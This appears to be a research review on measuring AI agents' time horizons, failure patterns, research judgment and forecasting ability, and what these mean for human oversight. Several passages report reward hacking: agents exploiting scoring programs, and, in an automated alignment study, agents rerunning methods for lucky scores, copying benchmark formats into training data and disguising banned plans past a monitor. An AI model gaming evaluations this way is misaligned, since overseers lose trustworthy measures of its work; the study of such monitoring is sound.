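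METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can. The length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). An AI agent then attempts each task in the set six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the scores.

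Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. The curve falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a smaller fraction if β is less than 1.

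METR counts work as one long task only if it doesn't divide easily into independent parts. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats searching millions of words for a few lines the same way. This definition excludes much of the work that overwhelms human overseers. One reviewer might need months to read an agent's logs, but a developer can divide them among hundreds of copies of a model. Length can protect human oversight only where each step depends on earlier ones, as in debugging a system where every repair exposes another fault.

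### How fast horizons are growing

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly one forecast went out of date. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. This task length, called the model's time horizon, had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had too few tasks hard enough to separate the newest models. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

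METR extended the suite in an update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used tasks that would take a person up to 200 hours, or five working weeks. They found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, with a range of about fivefold to fiftyfold across the interval. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

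Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Paying several experts to spend five weeks each on the same task would be very expensive, and METR had already struggled to time shorter ones. In the previous version of the suite, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons much more than the trend. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of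 2.3.

The trend is steadier than the horizons themselves because an error that doubles the estimated length of every task also doubles every horizon, which leaves the time between doublings unchanged. Only an error that varies with difficulty would distort the trend. For example, if METR had hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, they would have finished sooner and made those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

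Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, question what a longer horizon means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model therefore had to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

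Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and today's leading models are well past the flat stretch. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with task length beyond the earlier suite's maximum of about 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again between 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement could take a model from a one-week horizon to a five-week one. If it rose steeply over that range, horizons would stall while the models kept improving. Either pattern could mislead an overseer who treated the horizon as a direct measure of ability.

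Outside software, a task's length may predict AI success much less well. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, human time and AI success were only weakly related. They also cite a later study in which length was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If people in such fields reserved every task longer than a day for themselves, they would keep many tasks that AI does well and give it many that it does badly.

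### How agents fail during long tasks

An overseer also needs to know when an agent is likely to go wrong. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It would then get through 22 steps 80% of the time and 69 steps half the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, traces this idea to Toby Ord, who observed in 2025 that a constant failure rate for each minute of human working time fitted METR's data well. On that model,

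success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The agent completes half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.32h

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. That was nearly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The estimate was too high for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, based on figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on LessWrong. By spring 2026, METR's highest figures were about 12 hours at 50% and an hour and a half at 80%.

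| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Leading figures, spring 2026 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 30 min |

One possible explanation is that an agent's risk of failure is highest early in a task and then declines. An agent may be less likely to fail once it has understood the instructions and got the software running. Ord came to this view in February 2026, after other researchers fitted more flexible curves.

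The same pattern would appear if the failure rate were constant within each task but differed between tasks. Suppose the agent has a 50% horizon of 48 hours on half of all tasks and 3 hours on the other half. Across all tasks, it would succeed 50% of the time at nine hours and 80% of the time at two hours. That is well short of the 2.9 hours that a single constant rate would give, even though the failure rate doesn't decline during any task.

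Tasks of similar length differ in how reliably a model completes them. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same model repeated the same task, every run had the same result in 83% of cases, while a statistical model that ignored differences between tasks predicted about 60%.

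Zhao shows that we cannot tell which explanation is right from a time-horizon curve alone, but that repeated runs can help. If risk is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, however much the tasks differ. In the example above, two runs at a 4.5-hour task both succeed half the time, just as one run does at nine hours. The equivalent single task would be more than twice as long if risk declined during a task, and less than twice as long if risk rose.

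Zhao found no model in METR's data whose risk clearly declined. For the typical model in the newer data, succeeding at two tasks of the same length was as likely as succeeding at one task about 1.6 times as long, which suggests that risk rises. The result was weaker when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, and it nearly vanished when Zhao used only tasks with estimated times. For five leading models in the older data, Zhao could reject a constant or declining risk, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that repeated runs don't fail for some shared reason, such as a fault in the testing equipment. The results would also look the same if tasks simply got harder for AI faster than they got longer for people.

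Rising risk would make sense if early mistakes caused later ones. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which they did, in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, it stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

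People may handle long tasks better than AI models do. Zhao reports an analysis by Fergus Hamilton in which people's success rates fell much more slowly than AI models' as tasks got longer. On Hamilton's fitted curves, a person who completes half of all one-hour tasks would still complete about 20% of ten-hour tasks. Leading models that also complete half of all one-hour tasks would complete between 0.4% and 6% of the ten-hour ones. Even if people have this advantage, it may not come from being better at recovering from mistakes. People differ in what they know, so a few of them may find a difficult task easy, whatever its length. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because METR defines a task's length by how long it took the people who succeeded.

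Whatever the cause, an overseer has little reason to relax once an agent gets through the first few hours. Checking the work partway could help a lot. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task. It then has a 71% chance of completing each six-hour half. If a person checks each half and lets the agent retry it once after a failure, the chance of completing the whole task rises to 84%. This assumes that the checker recognises every failure and that each retry has an independent 71% chance of success. Retrying would not have helped on the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed.

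The success rate that matters also depends on what the overseer is worried about. A company that wants to replace a human reviewer with AI needs a very high success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a logistic curve that fits the spring 2026 figures implies about 44 seconds. Neither is a measurement, but they show that a 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to which tasks AI can do reliably. An agent trying to cause harm may need to succeed only once. At a constant failure rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task, which is little protection if it can try repeatedly without anyone noticing.

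### From benchmarks to real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. The experts who are timed on them have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Real work also depends on other people, and often no program can tell whether the result is good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores.

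OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, reports a 46% unassisted success rate on two- to four-hour tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents, up from 23% in March. In September, OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, because an agent can finish some three-day tasks and still fail at half of all three-hour ones.

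Success also varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Checking a training run is closer to an overseer's job than writing inference code is, so the agents did better on the work that people might have hoped to keep. But noticing that a run has stalled is much easier than deciding whether the resulting model is dangerous.

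These success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. They may hand over only tasks they expect an agent to complete, which would make the agents look better than they are. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

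The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to convert into a time horizon. If a typical task takes three hours and the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon would have grown from about 85 minutes to 2 hours 41 minutes, or 1.9 times. With a logistic curve as shallow as the one that fits METR's spring figures, it would have grown from 29 minutes to 2 hours 22 minutes, or 4.8 times. Growth of 1.9 times would be well behind METR's trend, while 4.8 times would be roughly in line with it. Success rates at several task lengths would show which estimate is closer.

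In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that progress on real work is far behind the benchmarks. Naam compares the 80% horizons of models inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart, estimating each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. These estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as the one Google measured. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times as long as those either company measured.

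Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, though, and may be too high. If the working week reported for METR's November update is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about an eighth as long, as it was in the spring, the 80% horizon would be about five hours. That would be 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times. The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests an internal 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, and a 40-hour week is about 16 times that.

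A 12-minute horizon at 80% success means that agents fail at one in five tasks that would take a person 12 minutes. Length can hardly be the main obstacle in tasks this short. Some of them may be impossible for any agent, for instance because it lacks a password or the request makes no sense, an objection Naam lists among those critics have raised. Even a modest share of such tasks would lower the 80% horizon sharply. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If agents failed at a constant rate over the course of a task, this would cut the 80% horizon by almost three-quarters but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter.

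Naam lists two more objections. The Epoch index may not be the best basis for the comparison, and Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use, may be well ahead of the other two companies. Even so, a sixteenfold gap at 50% would be too large to dismiss as measurement error. A gap that size is four doublings, which would take a little over 14 months at METR's current rate of growth if success on real work grew as fast, though Naam argues that it doesn't.

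METR's account of messiness explains much of the gap. In its original paper, METR rated tasks on 16 features that make work messier, including whether a mistake is irreversible and whether the agent uses up limited resources. An agent can retry most benchmark tasks with little loss, but a failed AI experiment can use up days of computing time, so the agent has to judge which experiments are worth running. METR's newer tests of judgment measure that ability more directly.

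Many short tasks are messy too. A researcher may need only five minutes to see that a test result is wrong, because a colleague mentioned last week that the test had changed. An agent without that information could miss the error even if it can complete much longer tasks. A developer could remove the researcher's advantage by giving the agent access to the team's messages.

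## Judgment without quick feedback

Deciding which experiments to run takes judgment, and judgment tasks in AI research are the best-documented case of people outperforming AI. Models that can finish week-long programming jobs still choose poorly between research ideas. But AI agents have beaten experienced researchers at reducing safety failures when they had a score to improve, so the human lead depends heavily on the lack of feedback.

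### Why missing feedback slows training

Success can be slow to appear, hard to establish or open to dispute. If a laboratory learns only after two years whether a research project succeeded, the model that recommended the project will be several versions out of date. Its developers will also struggle to tell how much the recommendation contributed, because the outcome depended on hundreds of later decisions and some luck.

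Experts can give an opinion sooner, but each judgment takes a lot of their time. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals. Four researchers each spent about half an hour on every group of three proposals, including time to discuss their disagreements. This took roughly 90 hours of expert work and produced 92 usable comparisons after filtering, or about one an hour. A program that tests code can grade thousands of attempts in an hour.

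Disagreement makes each opinion worth less. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers with probability a. Correct choices push the model in the right direction and wrong ones push it back, so the average push is proportional to 2a − 1. To stand out from the noise, that push needs a number of labels that grows as

1 / (2a − 1)²

Raters who are right 60% of the time would have to supply 16 times as many labels to match raters who are right 90% of the time, and even that is enough only if their errors are random. If most raters are swayed by confident prose, training a model on more of their labels makes it more confident but not more accurate.

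Developers use several substitutes for the missing check. One is a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, which another AI model can apply to thousands of answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used one in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to measure how a model responds to disguised harmful requests. A clear refusal scores 1, a refusal that gives a little help 2 to 4, meaningful partial help 5 to 7, and concrete help 8 to 10. Most people could apply that scale, but it is much harder to write down what makes a research idea promising.

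AI judges also make their own errors. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Other judges are too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) covers 1,099 machine-learning proposals, labelled using reviewers' soundness scores. On a subset that experts re-rated from the proposal alone, Llama 3.3, an older open model, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 56% of the weak proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

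Human preferences can capture qualities that nobody knows how to write down, but a model trained on them also learns to exploit whatever the raters overlook. For research ideas, developers could instead use citation counts or publication decisions, which are plentiful. However, a model trained on these would learn which ideas become popular, and those aren't always the ones that are right.

### METR's judgment tasks

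The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included judgment tasks as well as the coding tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than people.

METR's verdicts on the design task seem to conflict. Its staff found none of the designs useful, yet they judged that the newer models had improved to "borderline above the bar". These could both be true if a design could meet the bar without being useful, for example by being a draft worth revising. In that case, models can now produce a reasonable first draft, but METR would still have to do a lot of work before running the test.

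The change from one verbal grade to another shows improvement but not its rate, so we can't tell whether the gap between judgment and coding is growing or constant. A count of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same staff would have accepted, since researchers discard many of their own ideas. Two tasks are also a small sample of judgment. A model might fail at the first because it doesn't know which evaluations METR already has, which better access to documents could fix.

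Scoring arguments is closer to what an overseer does when reading a developer's case that a model is safe. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an answer key for this kind of work. The dataset contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts gave each critique separate ratings for how central its target was to the text, how successfully it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was and how much of it was irrelevant. A critique can be entirely correct and still score badly on centrality, as when a reviewer finds a wrong date in a safety report but misses that the main test never covered the dangerous behaviour.

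METR had seen a similar pattern in the agents that AI companies use internally. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions.

### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* tests a narrower skill than METR's tasks, but with more data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't cover. Ten researchers took part, four per question. They scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart.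 That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer.

To estimate how well people do on the test, Baig and colleagues used the scores of the two researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from chance. A simple calculation gives the human figure a margin of about 9 points. Both margins should be wider because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

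Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but no other model improved consistently. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier choices, only some did better, and the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. Whatever made them better agents had apparently done little for their performance here. A gap in rate would produce this pattern, although a test with 92 pairs could easily miss a modest improvement.

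A model that can't tell two proposals apart gets about half the pairs right. To do much worse, it has to distinguish them and consistently prefer the wrong one. Fable 5 seems to have done this on part of the test. Baig and colleagues report that it matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it matched the experts on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where random guessing would match about 9.

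In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. The researchers and the models had the same instructions, which said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Part of the human lead therefore comes from a specific bias that developers might train away fairly quickly.

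### What the labels measure

The labels in *TASTE* record which proposals researchers preferred. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which ideas worked. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and sometimes rated proposals outside their own area.

The researchers also disagreed a lot. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the conversation rose to 68%, but only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the first researcher was strongly confident. At lower confidence it stayed around chance. So the 77% figure describes people's performance on pairs that a person had already found clear, and the test provides little evidence about who would do better on the rest.

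The human lead still has some value despite this selection. A plan that sends each case to the better judge has to identify the cases where people are reliable, and strong confidence after a discussion seems to be one way to do that. But such a plan would leave most decisions without a reliable judge, human or AI.

Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause:

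| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
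| Other | 19% |

Careful reading could remove some of these disagreements, and experiments could eventually settle the largest group. Others are about how much weight to give novelty relative to importance, which no experiment can settle. If a model disagrees with the label on one of those pairs, it may simply weigh the two differently.

Where a pair does have a right answer, errors in the labels hide some of the difference between people and AI. Suppose the researcher who set the label and the researchers who checked it were each right with probability a, and made their errors independently. They would agree with probability

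a² + (1 − a)²

If the researchers' errors were independent, agreement of 77% implies that each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match only 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. The gap in accuracy between the researchers and the model would be 23 points, compared with a 17-point gap in agreement. If the researchers shared some of their errors, they would be less accurate than this, and a model might lose points for correct answers.

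A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their choices while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time and better tools, both the researchers and the models might do much better, and it isn't obvious which would improve more.

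How Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 graded early drafts, and only the better ones went forward. If AI judges tend to notice the same flaws, this step would have removed many of the flaws the models could have caught and left the ones they miss. Models might do better on unfiltered proposals, which are closer to what a funder receives.

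### When there is a score to improve

Some safety research provides quick feedback. An Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, for example, covered ten measurable alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could read each other's results, and they repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

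On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, it has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that left any of them unimproved scored zero overall. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test.

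Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 human researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten alignment failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which agents chose their own direction, which is a fairer test of the value of human judgment. The results were similar.

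The agents' methods may have had drawbacks that the scores didn't reflect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could catch only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, but noise alone would rarely lower all ten scores.

Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a banned plan. None of these attempts were included in the reported results. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation.

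The approach also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Trained on this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

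### How both results can hold

An agent that can test its ideas doesn't need to be good at choosing between them. If one idea in 50 works, an agent that picks one at random has a 2% chance of success. If it can test 150 random picks and keep the best, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). *TASTE* is like the single pick, while Chen and colleagues gave their agents something close to the 150 tests.

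The agents built on each other's work rather than choosing at random, and in one trial they did worse without access to each other's findings. Other evidence also suggests that models can make good research decisions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses that rate AI's "experimental research taste" above a human expert baseline. People still seem to be better at one part of research judgment, which is assessing an idea before anyone has tried it.

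Choosing a question may also be harder for AI than choosing a method. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste (deciding what problem to work on) from tactical taste (deciding how to approach it). Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those in published work by a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) appears to show the reverse. Shanshan Zhong and colleagues gave six models research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, the models were scored on predicting what people went on to do, so a better method that nobody tried would count as a miss. Hall and Myers instead asked whether the model's study was better than the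 human one. Until researchers test both skills in the same field with the same standard, it is unclear which skill will remain with humans for longer.

Training on problems that give feedback might eventually improve judgment on problems that don't. The *TASTE* researcher who replied to readers on LessWrong expects developers to build plenty of benchmarks for judgment on problems with feedback, but is unsure how much will carry over. The researcher also argued that models would probably be much stronger already if gains on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred easily to others. The near-chance scores of models that lead on agent benchmarks are consistent with weak transfer.

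### Which oversight jobs depend on each skill

Reducing a known failure during training mostly requires the skill that Chen and colleagues measured. Once a developer has good benchmarks for sycophancy, AI can search for a training method that reduces it, and people may add little by suggesting where to start. The same should be true of adjusting a monitor to catch more of a labelled set of past incidents.

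Someone still has to decide what to measure. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues manually inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They found that agents working on only one benchmark didn't produce a method that generalised, so a poor choice of tests could have spoiled the result. When testing a new model, the ability to choose what to measure matters most if the model misbehaves in a way nobody has seen before, because no benchmark for that behaviour exists yet. METR's design task comes closest to measuring this ability. Red-teaming also requires testers to anticipate an adversary, and METR found in June that AI agents were weak at this.

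Reviewing a safety case, deciding whether to pause a training run, and choosing which safety research to fund all involve judging an argument before the outcome is known. *TASTE* imitates the last of these decisions. The evidence supports keeping people in these jobs for now, but it doesn't support relying on one person's quick opinion. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed reliably only after they had talked to a colleague, and only when they felt sure. To benefit from human judgment, a developer would need to give reviewers time to confer and a way to record their doubts.

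The boundary between the two groups of jobs may move as models improve. Each method in the Anthropic study needed about half an hour of training, so five agents could test roughly 150 methods within two days. Some failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and five agents might complete only a handful of tests for those failures in the same time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

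## Predicting long-run consequences

An AI agent that can finish a five-week programming job may still be bad at predicting how the program will affect the company that uses it. The agent can run the code as it works and fix whatever breaks, but a prediction about the program's effects five years from now can't be corrected this way before the company has to decide whether to use the program. METR's time horizons measure only how well agents carry out work. Plans that reserve long-run consequences for human judgment depend on people being able to foresee those consequences, or at least to do so better than AI.

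### How far ahead people can see

In the best-known test of expert foresight, run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions on topics such as inflation, elections and wars (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than the simple rule of always predicting more of the same. Experts who drew on many sources and doubted themselves did better than those who applied one big idea to everything, but formal statistical models beat both groups.

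Most of those questions concerned events one to five years ahead. Tetlock later co-led the team that won a US intelligence agency's 2011–2015 forecasting tournament. The team's best members became known as superforecasters, but their reputation rests on much shorter-range forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013.

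Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance and another gives each a 60% chance. When an event happens, the first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second 0.16. When it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.36. The more confident forecaster does better if eight of the ten events happen, averaging 0.17 against 0.20, but worse if only seven do, averaging 0.25 against 0.22.

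Some of Tetlock's experts also made forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, which nobody could fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analysed the answers of 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated where borders would change or regions break away. The table compares their average Brier scores with a benchmark that gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. This benchmark is demanding because nobody could have known that share in advance.

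| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: benchmark | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Nuclear specialists did well even when forecasting 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and test nuclear weapons, and 9% to the rest. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew two and a half times as fast.

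In a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same researchers measured how well specialists could tell cases that would change from cases that wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As forecasts went from 5 to 25 years ahead, the specialists' score barely fell for nuclear weapons, from 0.98 to 0.97, but fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for borders. One explanation is that a country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, so specialists know what to look for, while borders change for too many reasons.

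These results show that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, which many sceptics had thought impossible. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. The effects of a new AI system have few precedents, so predicting them is probably more like predicting border changes than predicting the spread of nuclear weapons.

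### AI forecasters in 2026

AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test made up of dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which makes them a better test of judgment.

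In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would match them in late 2026. Slightly ahead of that projection, in July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models with automated news searches, was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters.

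The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI more directly, by having both answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of them, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

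100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for it)

A score of −20 would mean that the bots gave a 41% probability to an outcome the Pros gave 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score for each season in which the two teams competed.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
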